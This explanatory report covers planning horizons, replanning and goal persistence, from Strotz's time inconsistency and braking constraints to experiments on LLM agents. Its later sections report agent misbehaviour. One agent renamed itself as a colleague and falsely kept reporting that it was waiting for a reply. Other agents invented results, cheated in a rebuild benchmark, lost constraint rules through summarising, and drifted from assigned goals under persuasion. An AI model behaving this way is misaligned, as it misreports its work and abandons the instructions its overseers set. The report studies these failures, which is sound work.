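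The project also illustrates this if the agent gives full weight to the current step and half weight to every later one. Starting now is worth −1 + ½(−1 − 1 + 10) = 3, and starting at the next step is worth ½ × 7 = 3.5. The agent prefers to start at the next step, and when that step arrives it prefers to wait again. Strotz calls this the "mañana effect". The tie at 7 is different because the agent there doesn't discount at all, which meets Strotz's condition for consistent plans. That agent postpones out of indifference, while Strotz's person wants to reverse his earlier decision each time.

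Strotz offers such a person two strategies. One is to precommit, by preventing or penalizing a later change of course. His examples are savings plans and his own choice to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest. The other strategy, which he calls consistent planning, is to reject any plan that one won't later carry out. If the agent with the project expects to keep postponing forever, it must choose between starting now, worth 3, and never starting, worth 0, so it should start now. But if it trusts itself to start at the next step, waiting looks better again, so the method works only if the agent predicts its own behavior accurately.

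Strotz also argues that people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. An agent in a noisy world has the same reason to keep replanning. A binding commitment protects it against endless delay, but leaves it less able to respond to unexpected obstacles.

### Steps that can't be undone

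A car traveling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. If its planner looks only 30 m ahead, the car will hit a wall across the road at √(400 − 360) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h, even if it brakes fully as soon as the wall comes into view. Replanning more often can't prevent the crash, because no safe action remains by the time any plan includes the wall.

Control engineers deal with this by adding a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a state from which the agent can stay safe. In the simplest version for the car, each plan must end with the car stopped within the road it can see, as if a wall stood at the edge of its view. With a view of 30 m, this limits the speed to √(2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 19.0 m/s, so the car stays safe by driving 1 m/s slower.

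The commitment interval also matters. If the car replans only every half second, it may travel for that long before it responds to something new. Its speed v must then satisfy 0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 30, which lowers the limit to 16.2 m/s.

The constraint keeps the car safe across replans as well as within each plan. If the current plan ends with the car at rest, then at the next replan the car can always follow what is left of the old plan and stay stopped. A car that has a safe plan now will therefore have one at the next replan too, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. This relies on a correct model of the brakes and on nothing moving into a stretch of road that looked clear. To allow for surprises such as a pedestrian stepping out, the planner has to meet the constraint for each one it is designed to handle.

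A safety constraint is much less restrictive than a terminal constraint that forces each plan to end near the target, because the car may stop anywhere on the road. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its plans must instead end with enough fuel to reach a runway. The clinic's manager could apply the same rule by rejecting any six-week plan that ends with the old clinic demolished and too little money to finish the new one.

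These constraints rule out some good plans. An agent that must always be able to retreat will pass up a project that requires an irreversible step, even one that is very likely to succeed. The agent also needs to know which states it can recover from, and that may be the hardest thing to judge on an unfamiliar project.

### Planning only for the expected case

A planner can plan all the way to its goal and still fail if it ignores what might go wrong on the way. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner of this kind that unexpectedly won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. In the competition's problems, actions had random outcomes. A server simulated the world, and each program had up to 30 attempts at each problem.

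Most entrants used the probabilities, but FF-Replan discarded them. It replaced each action's possible outcomes with the most likely one, gave the simplified problem to an existing planner called FF, and followed the resulting plan until something unexpected happened. Then it planned again from the new situation. A later version treated every possible outcome as a separate action, as if the planner could choose which one occurred.

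The following table gives the number of successful attempts out of 30 on five of the 2004 problems. Yoon and colleagues ran the later version themselves after the contest.

| Problem | Can one bad outcome end the attempt? | 2004 winner | Later version | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tires, with roadside help | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat tires, no roadside help | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Journeys whose steps usually fail and need repeating | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |
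| Tower of Hanoi with a risky shortcut | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two flat-tire problems make the clearest comparison. In both, driving always carries a small chance of a flat. In the version without roadside help, one route has spare tires along it and the other has none, and a flat without a spare ends the attempt. FF-Replan does not favor the route with spares, because its plans either leave out flats or treat them as avoidable by choice. In the version where the driver can phone for a spare, at a penalty, ignoring the risk of a flat does not lower the success rate.

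The 2004 winner failed on the journeys for the opposite reason. It planned for the most likely result of each step, which was failure, so it found no plan that reached the destination, where a person would have kept trying. Planning for the most likely case can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Nobody entered FF-Replan in the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues tested two versions of it on the problems. The later, optimistic version had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine problem sets. Averaged over all nine, their figures come to about 77% for the optimistic version, 54% for the official winner and 41% for the version that had won in 2004. The 2004 version, which planned for the likeliest outcome, would therefore have lost in 2006.

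Yoon and colleagues attributed the program's success partly to easy problems. The explosions mattered less in the 2006 version of the exploding blocks, and the program seems to have been lucky on some tire problems that required a careful choice of route. They suggested that organizers use a replanner when designing future problems, to make sure it does badly on some.

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) sets out which problems defeat this kind of planner, and a blog post by treszkai (2018), *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, explains the conditions informally. The problem must have more than one way to reach the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which way it goes. It must also have a dead end that one choice makes more likely than another, although either choice might still lead to the goal. If every choice carries the same risk of a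 dead end, a planner that accounts for the risk can't do better than one that ignores it.

Their simplest example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If he calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If he climbs down alone, he has a 40% chance of falling and breaking his neck. Climbing down will most likely succeed, so a planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the fall and picks climbing because it is the shorter plan. A planner that assumes it can choose each action's outcome and looks for the shortest route picks the same plan, and replanning can't help him if he falls.

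One repair is to give each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. A safe descent alone then has a penalty of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a penalty of 0, so the planner calls for help. But treszkai notes that this repair still gives poor answers on many other problems. Suppose one action reaches the goal half the time and is otherwise fatal. A second action has three outcomes that lead safely to the goal, each with a probability of 30%, and is fatal the other 10% of the time. The repaired planner compares single paths, so it prefers 50% to 30% and chooses the first action, even though the second succeeds 90% of the time.

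Replanning can also perform poorly where there are no dead ends. *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem* examines journeys on a road network where some roads may be blocked. The usual method is to follow the shortest route that might be open, however unlikely, and the paper shows that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. For example, suppose a route over a mountain pass is 100 km long but open only 1% of the time, and the driver learns whether it is open only after 90 km. A reliable road to the same destination is 110 km long. A driver using the usual method tries the pass first, usually has to return to the start and take the reliable road, and travels 288 km on average.

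The earlier results on small noise don't contradict this, because a broken neck or a 90 km dead end isn't a small disturbance.

Some remedies don't require a complete contingent plan. Yoon and colleagues tried simulating each available action several times, letting FF-Replan play out the rest, and comparing the average results. This adds a single step of lookahead that takes chance into account, and a prototype improved results on the 2006 exploding blocks by a significant margin. *Depth-based Short-sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* introduces a planner that prepares for what may happen over a limited number of actions, t, so that it can always carry out at least t actions without replanning. If t is large enough, its policy is complete. Both methods use the extra computing to consider the different things that could happen next, which the climber failed to do.

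### Facing an opponent

A weak point in a plan is far more dangerous when an opponent can exploit it than when only chance can make it fail. Suppose the clinic needs ten plots of land, and each purchase has a one-in-fifty chance of falling through for some unrelated reason. All ten will go through about 82% of the time. But if the manager has bought nine plots and the owner of the tenth finds out, he can demand almost any price and has every reason to do so.

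A player with a short planning window can miss a forced win, as in this counting game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can force a win by always leaving a multiple of four. Suppose she doesn't know this rule, looks only three moves ahead (her move, the reply and her next move), and picks at random when she can't see a forced win. She will find the win if five, six or seven counters are left on her turn, but not earlier.

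She wins about 90% of games against an opponent who also moves at random. Against one who knows the rule, she wins only if she guesses the one correct move out of three on four turns in a row, which happens in one game in 81, or about 1.2%. Her planning window is the same in both cases, but the random opponent often gives back the advantage after she makes a mistake, while the skilled one never does. She would have to look eleven moves ahead, to the end of the game, to find the correct first move by search alone.

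A planner facing a capable opponent has to assume the worst reply, rather than average over what might happen next as she could if she faced only chance. How far ahead she needs to look therefore depends on the opponent as well as the task, because an opponent who can see five moves ahead can set a trap for anyone who sees only four.

A fixed window can lead a program to make its own position worse, a problem chess programmers call the horizon effect. A program that is about to lose a piece may find a pointless sacrifice that delays the loss by two moves, putting it beyond the window. The program then scores the position as if it had saved the piece. The usual remedy is to search past the fixed depth wherever captures are still pending, until the position is quiet.

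Knowledge can also replace search here, as it can against nature. The rule of leaving a multiple of four works as an exact terminal value, so a player who knows it needs to look only one move ahead, even against a perfect opponent. Sometimes the planner can remove the weak point altogether. The clinic's manager could buy an option on each of the ten plots, a right to purchase at an agreed price, before she completes any purchase. No owner could then hold up the project, so she wouldn't need to predict what each might do.

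### How long does the window have to be?

For some problems, operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like factories, stores and transport, gives an exact answer to how far ahead a planner needs to look. This point is called the forecast horizon, and no information beyond it can change the best first decision. An agent that can see that far has no reason to look further before it acts.

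Suppose the clinic has opened and needs 10 boxes of gloves in each of weeks 1, 2 and 3, and 40 boxes in week 4. A delivery costs £30 whatever its size, and keeping a box from one week to the next costs £1. The storeroom is empty at the start, and the clinic must never run out. The best size for the first order depends on how far ahead the manager plans.

| Weeks considered | Best first order | Could later needs change it? |
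|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 boxes | Yes |
| 2 | 20 boxes | Yes |
| 3 | 30 boxes | Yes |
| 4 | 30 boxes | No |

With three weeks in view, the manager gets the right answer but can't be sure of it, because it depends on demand in week 4. If the clinic needed only 10 boxes that week, the best plan for the four weeks would be two deliveries of 20, costing £80 in total. Starting with 30 boxes would cost at least £90 over the same period.

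The clinic needs 40 boxes in week 4. Storing them for even one week would cost £40, which is more than the £30 for a fresh delivery, so every best plan includes a delivery in week 4, whatever the clinic needs later. That delivery can supply everything from then on, so she can plan the first three weeks separately. One delivery of 30 boxes costs £60 including storage, two deliveries cost £70, and three cost £90. The forecast horizon is four weeks because she can place the first order without knowing what the clinic will need after that.

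How far ahead a plan must look depends on quantities such as delivery cost and stopping distance. If a delivery cost £300, a need for 40 boxes in week 4 would no longer force a new delivery that week, and the manager would have to look further ahead. For the car at 20 m/s, if all that matters is arriving soon without hitting anything, the horizon is the stopping distance plus the distance the car covers before it next replans. The car doesn't need to brake yet for a wall 100 m away.

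Some decisions have no useful forecast horizon. Whether to build the clinic with twenty rooms or forty may depend on the town's population in thirty years, however much the manager learns about the next two. She needs a terminal value, such as an estimate of what spare rooms will be worth. She can also test how much the distant future matters by planning for several plausible versions of it. If the same first step is best in all of them, she can take it now without deciding which version is right.

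*Towards probabilistic plan management* uses probability to limit the planning window in large scheduling problems, where replanning during the work can take too much computing to be practical. Its method estimates how far ahead it needs to consider tasks when it repairs a schedule. It decides whether to replan based on how likely a broken constraint is to occur in practice, so a conflict in the schedule isn't enough to trigger a new plan. This takes less computing but gives up the certainty of a forecast horizon.

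Decisions in a single project can have very different horizons. When the clinic's manager assigns a crew to Tuesday's work, she may need to think only about the next few days, but when she orders the lift, she has to consider how far along the building will be in thirty weeks. Her six-week planning window is longer than most of her decisions require, but much too short for a few, including the lift order.

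## Do AI agents do better with a fixed plan or with replanning?

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends partly on how fast its surroundings change. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff showed this with simulated agents in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). The agents moved around a grid where holes appeared and disappeared, and scored points by filling holes in time. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents scored higher when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones lost time reviewing plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they stopped heading for holes that no longer existed.

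Designers of language-model agents must also choose how long an agent should follow a plan before reviewing it. Reviewing a plan takes extra computing, and the revised plan may be worse than the old one.

### Three designs

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a plan made of tool calls with the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" To answer it, an agent has to look up Google's headcount, find out who owns Instagram, look up the owner's headcount, and compare the two figures.

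In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes all four steps at once and ordinary software carries them out. The model cannot change the later steps during execution. In a step-by-step design, the model chooses one action, reads the result, reasons about it and chooses the next action. The best-known version is called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". With on-demand replanning, the model writes all four steps and the software carries them out until one fails. The model then reads the results so far and writes a new plan for the rest.

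The designs behave differently when something goes wrong. If the database stores headcounts under "employee_counts" and the plan specifies "employees", the lookup may return nothing. A plan-then-execute agent is then stuck, while agents using the other two designs can try a different term.

Otani and colleagues point out that after a step fails, a step-by-step agent and an on-demand replanner have the same information, because both give the model the original question and every action and result so far. The only difference is that the step-by-step agent also calls the model after steps that succeed. Many earlier comparisons used fixed plans that the agent couldn't revise, so they couldn't separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect of being unable to recover.

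### Full plans against step-by-step work

To make a fairer comparison, Otani and colleagues gave step-by-step agents and on-demand replanners the same tools, examples and nearly identical instructions. They tested four models on about 3,000 tasks, three times each. Most tasks required a chain of queries to a structured database, and the rest required searching Wikipedia.

The table below shows the accuracy of step-by-step work minus the accuracy of full plans with on-demand replanning, in percentage points. A positive figure means step-by-step work was more accurate.

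| Question set | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −3.8 |
| GrailQA (database) | +0.1 | −2.3 | +1.7 | −15.4 |
| WebQSP (database) | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| GraphQ (database) | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | +3.2 | −1.2 | +9.8 | −2.6 |

Seventeen of the 20 differences are smaller than four points, and they go in both directions. Full plans do better in two of the three large ones, both with Gemini-3-Flash, and step-by-step work does better in the third, with Qwen3 on the Wikipedia questions. So the two designs are roughly equal overall, but the choice can matter a lot for a particular model.

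Step-by-step agents used more input than agents with full plans in every case, between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much and typically two to three times. Each time an agent calls the model, it must send the question, the descriptions of the tools and a record of what has happened. Suppose the question and descriptions take 3,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and each completed step adds 200. Calling the model before each of ten steps then takes 39,000 tokens of input, while writing a full plan and replanning after steps 3 and 6 takes 10,800 (calculated for this report).

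The saving was larger on KQA Pro, where the agent had 27 tools to read about, than on the Wikipedia questions, where it had two. It applied mainly to what the models read. With full plans, only GPT-5-mini also wrote less, while the other three models wrote more.

Otani and colleagues tested whether working step by step helps more on complicated questions. They measured each task's depth, the longest chain of calls that depend on one another, and its breadth, the total number of calls divided by the depth. The question about Google takes four calls and has a depth of three, so its breadth is 4/3. Greater depth and breadth lowered accuracy under both designs, usually by about the same amount.

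They also made the tools stricter, by requiring the exact database terms or by using only the top search result. Again, the two designs usually lost a similar number of points. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception on the Wikipedia questions, where it lost 19.0 points working step by step and 6.5 with full plans. By contrast, GPT-5-mini lost 6.7 points with full plans and gained slightly working step by step.

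When Gemini-3-Flash worked step by step, it often repeated a failed call word for word. With the less forgiving search, it repeated at least one call on 67% of the Wikipedia tasks, compared with 14% when it used full plans. On one task, it searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent the same query again. When it had to write a new plan after an error, it reworded the query or turned to the other director in the question. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing the whole remaining plan prompts the model to rethink its approach, but they didn't test this explanation.

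These tasks suit on-demand replanning because most failures are easy to detect. The software counts a call as failed if it returns no valid result, and then makes a new plan. If a call returned the headcount of the wrong company, the software would not detect the error and would continue with its existing plan.

Suppose each of ten steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, and the agent repairs every error it notices but no others. By this report's calculation, it will finish correctly 95% of the time if it notices 90% of errors, 78% if it notices half, and 60% if it notices none. Working step by step improves these odds only if the model, reading each result, notices errors that the software would miss.

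Chen and colleagues treat this experiment as a challenge to the habit of replanning at every step, but not as the test that their rule about predictable settings still lacks. Otani and colleagues likewise limit their claim to well-defined tasks and say that step-by-step work may still be better for exploration.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

In the experiment on full plans, software carried out the steps, so the agent couldn't depart from the plan. In many other systems, a model writes a plan and passes it as text to a step-by-step agent, which may not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often such agents followed the plan. They counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took extra actions in between.

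They ran three models on three main sets of tasks: ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text), Mind2Web (navigating websites) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). Agents kept to the plan in 22% to 45% of runs in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, but in only 12% in the ninth, Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench. The figures were higher on WebArena, another set of web tasks, at 42% to 68%.

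Longer plans were harder to keep. On ALFWorld, agents kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

These percentages are rough. Two people who independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only moderately better than chance, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The automatic check agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan also isn't always a mistake. For example, an agent that finds the mug on the table has no reason to search the cupboards, even if its plan began with them.

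Oota and colleagues tested whether keeping to a plan helps by building programs that each enforce one way of working. One carries out a fixed plan, and another revises the remaining plan after each step. A third divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers. A fourth tries several plans independently and uses a judge model to pick the best attempt. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that each model completed.

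| Design | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no written plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| Step by step, with a plan the agent may ignore | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Replanning after each step, enforced | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Subgoals given to workers | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Several plans tried, best attempt kept | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

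Oota and colleagues emphasize the rise in DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92%, which compares a single attempt with a program that makes several attempts and keeps the best. Making DeepSeek follow one fixed plan raised its success rate only to 55.6%. Extra attempts explain much of the remaining gain, since the subgoal design reached 96.3% with up to three retries. Trying several plans also requires an environment that the agent can reset between attempts, which is possible in a household simulator but not on a building site.

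Enforcing a plan seems to help somewhat. Across all four sets of tasks and three models, an enforced fixed plan beat an optional plan in nine of the 12 combinations, tied in one and lost in two, both on WebArena (counted for this report). The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of enforcement, because the model chose what kind of plan to write in the optional version.

In the same data, replanning after each step had a higher success rate than a fixed plan in seven of the 12 combinations, and the fixed plan did better in the other five. Four of the margins were under three points, so this is close to a draw.

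Replanning did better than a fixed plan with all three models on ALFWorld, where an agent often has to find out where things are. On SWE-bench, replanning scored two points higher with DeepSeek but six points lower with Qwen and eight points lower with Gemma. DeepSeek did better with replanning on all four sets of tasks, while Qwen did better with a fixed plan on three of the four. This suggests that the benefit of replanning depends on both the task and how well the model revises a plan.

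Scores for the written plans did little to predict which tasks would succeed. On ALFWorld, another model scored how well each plan suited its task, and the correlation between score and success was never above 0.18. DeepSeek's optional plans scored among the highest, but it completed only 48% of those tasks.

Models did worse in 11 of the 12 combinations when they picked a design for each task than when they used the best single design throughout. DeepSeek completed 72% of ALFWorld tasks when it picked the designs, and 79% when it was also shown examples of tasks paired with suitable designs. A developer who knows the kind of task in advance may therefore get better results by testing the designs and choosing one than by letting the model choose.

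### What a new plan corrects

A second plan can be better than the first because the agent has learned something in the meantime. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. If an agent got stuck, it could write one new plan, either continuing from the last step that had worked or starting over. Replanning raised the share of subgoals completed and the share of whole tasks completed. GPT-5-nano improved substantially, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little.

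GPT-5-nano's new plans looked less like the plans of human experts. When it wrote plans in ordinary language, the share of expert steps they matched exactly fell from 61% to 56%. But the agent could carry out more of the new steps, because it had written them after seeing how the website worked. Part of the gain may also have come from having a second try, since the experiment didn't separate that effect from the effect of a better plan.

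When Aghzal and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano plans based on the experts' steps, it still completed only 36% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. In one run on an amusement-park site, the agent failed to select a park from a menu, then reopened the menu and tried the same selection twice more. Replanning can avoid such a menu if there is another way to reach the page, but it can't make the agent better at using menus.

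Replanning can also leave the original error in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It could have reconsidered on any of those turns, but it never checked whether it had asked the right person.

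Wang and colleagues looked for the original error in 95 other failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In the collection that supplied most of the runs, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run and led to a visible failure about two-thirds of the run's length later. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the original errors, and invented facts or results for another 26%.

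In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. They retried, replanned or responded in some other way in 34 runs, but none of these responses completely removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in a different form. The clinic's manager would make the same mistake if she rescheduled the crews every Monday around a steel delivery that nobody had ordered.

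Going back to an earlier point wouldn't have solved most of these problems. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error. They judged that an independent checker reading the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, though they didn't rerun the agents to test this.

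This study can't show how often replanning works, because it includes only runs that failed. A run in which a new plan fixed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Claude, an AI model, did the classification, and the researchers didn't measure how well it agreed with people applying the same scheme. They did compare its findings with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The finding that agents change their actions while keeping their mistaken beliefs is plausible, but the exact percentages need confirmation.

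### How far ahead do models look?

An agent that replans at every step may still look many steps ahead, as a chess program does. Otani and colleagues call step-by-step work "single-step horizon" planning, but they controlled how many actions the model committed to at once, which may have been fewer than it considered.

Researchers can look for unwritten plans by probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to see what information it contains. If the classifier can predict later steps of the model's reasoning before the model writes them, the model has in some sense already prepared them. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used this approach and found that the models mostly prepared their reasoning a little at a time, without a precise plan for the whole.

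An agent can plan beyond its model's short internal horizon by writing a plan of, say, 20 steps, saving it and rereading it before each action. The written plan carries the long-range information, much as a terminal value does for a controller. But the experiments on plan-following show that agents often don't follow such plans as written, especially long ones.

An agent that chooses each step only by how good that step looks can miss delayed rewards. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. It proposes having the model look ahead explicitly and use estimates of later outcomes when choosing its first step.

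Explicit lookahead needs reasonably accurate predictions of what each action will do. Chen and colleagues describe agents that use a world model, a learned simulation of their environment, to try out actions before taking them. Small errors in the simulation build up over a long imagined sequence, so its later steps diverge from what would really happen. They also cite a comparison of world models in which the length of a model's effective memory limited how far ahead it was useful to plan.

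The ALFWorld agents that tried several plans and kept the best result avoided prediction errors by testing the plans in the environment itself. This approach is suitable only where a failed attempt does little harm.

### Which tasks favor which design?

Newer models have surpassed the ones in these experiments. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all date from 2025 and were small, inexpensive models even then. The versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma that Oota and colleagues tested are more recent, but they weren't the strongest available either. The 36% success rate on web tasks is therefore a poor guide to what the best agents can now do, and habits such as repeating a failed query may have become less common. The comparisons between designs may hold up better, but they varied so much among small models that it isn't safe to assume they apply to much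 stronger ones.

With that reservation, the evidence favors making a full plan and replanning only when needed if the tools are familiar, the data stay the same while the agent works, and failures are easy to detect. For example, an agent looking up a series of records in a company database can work out the queries in advance and replan if one returns nothing. Checking every successful step uses more compute and, in most of the direct tests, improved accuracy little or not at all.

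The case for working step by step is stronger when each result determines what to do next, as when someone searches a house for a lost object. A plan made at the start can list places to look but can't include a response to every unexpected clue. More frequent checks also make sense when a wrong result looks like a right one, provided the agent compares the result with what it believes. The experimental support here is weaker and comes mainly from the ALFWorld results and Kinny and Georgeff's simulations.

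A fixed plan makes sense mainly when very little can go wrong, or when the model's revisions do more harm than good. Harmful revisions would explain why fixed plans beat replanning for Qwen and Gemma on SWE-bench.

For longer tasks, the most promising approach combines a lasting overall plan with flexible work on each part. The design that gave subgoals to separate workers had the highest success rate on SWE-bench with all three models. Its advantage over ordinary step-by-step agents on ALFWorld also grew as the tasks became longer. The clinic's manager similarly keeps the drawings and milestones but changes the weekly schedule.

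An agent can check its plan more often in some parts of a task than in others. It can run ten routine database queries without stopping, then pause before it sends a payment or deletes a file, because a mistake there may be impossible to undo. The direct comparison of full plans and step-by-step work covered only question answering, with at most 30 tool calls per task. It therefore gives little guidance about actions like payments and deletions, or about projects that last for weeks, in which an agent has to keep the same goal through hundreds of new plans.

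## What keeps the goal the same from one replan to the next?

With a fixed plan, the clinic's manager has to understand the goal only on the day she writes the calendar. If she replans every Monday, she has to understand it about a hundred times, and each new plan can only be as good as her understanding of the goal that morning.

Suppose each week's work moves a project one unit toward that week's target. If the target stays the same for 104 weeks, the project moves 104 units. If the target lies in a new random direction every Monday, most of the work cancels out, and the project typically ends up √104, or about 10, units from where it started (calculated for this report). This can happen even when every weekly plan is excellent and the manager, unlike an agent that keeps postponing a project, works hard every week.

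How the manager carries the goal from one week to the next therefore matters. Suppose she copies it from last week's notes every Monday, and each copy has a 1% chance of changing it permanently. After two years, or 104 copies, there is a 35% chance that the goal is still the original one. If she instead rereads the signed contract every Monday and misreads it 1% of the time, she works toward the wrong goal for about one week in two years. Rereading corrects errors in the goal, just as observing the site corrects errors in the plan.

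A language model keeps nothing between calls except what training built in, so the software around it has to supply the goal each time. It can resend the original instructions or pass on notes the agent wrote earlier. A person or another agent can restate the goal too. Training may also have left the model with dispositions that favor some outcomes over others, whatever the instructions say.

### What summaries leave out

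A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run approaches this limit, the software usually has the model summarize its work, then deletes the history and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the software also deletes the original instructions, the model sees only what the summary repeats of them.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what such summaries keep. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The opening message set three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no submission that wraps or derives from the original. The software explicitly requested lasting constraints in every summary, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth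 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule dropped from one can't reappear in later ones. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, so part of the rise may come from models that omit more rules writing more of the later summaries. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so lost rules didn't cause it.

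Summaries preserved the goal much better than the rules. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries left out 6% of the requirements for what to build, compared with 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They attribute this to the agent's ability to recover the task from its own files. Similarly, a new manager can tell from a half-built clinic what she is supposed to build, but not that the town promised the neighbors quiet Sundays.

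Repeated summarizing can also erase details of the goal. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, placed 20 project constraints in a long conversation, including a client's veto on one database and a legally required server location. After three rounds of summarizing, the model had lost 53% of them. It filled the gaps with ordinary defaults without expressing doubt, so only someone who remembered the constraints would have noticed.

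The simplest fix is not to summarize the original instructions. *RECAP* (2026) describes a design that keeps the task prompt through every compaction and adds the latest summary after it. This protects what the user wrote at the start, but an instruction that arrives partway through would still be kept only if the summary included it.

Summaries can also add aims that nobody gave the agent. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines a widely used summarizer and finds that 67.7% of the pending work it recorded had no source in what the environment had returned. These entries aren't necessarily wrong, since an agent has to think of its own next steps, but after compaction the agent can't distinguish its earlier guesses from established facts. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failure traced back to an action that carried out a specific summary entry.

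### Pushing agents off their goals

An agent can also follow a different goal even when it can still see its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, called this goal drift and tested it with a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. Every simulated quarter, the agent received prices and bought or sold shares, while news stories and emails from investors argued for the other goal without directly ordering the agent to switch.

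The drift score measures how far the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks falls below the share in an undisturbed run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each setting.

After 30 quarters under pressure, agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly for every model when the instructions described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other.

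A second experiment tested whether an agent would get stuck on a temporary goal. The instructions told it to build up profits first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund had met a target. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers then scored the next ten quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of its old holdings. The other models also drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones.

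To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain much. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless ones, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that agents imitate their own record, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. A replanner can therefore drift from its goal by imitating the same record it uses to correct its plan.

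In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the original 30-quarter test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, showed essentially no drift.

That changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued its drift over the next ten quarters. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a long run with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

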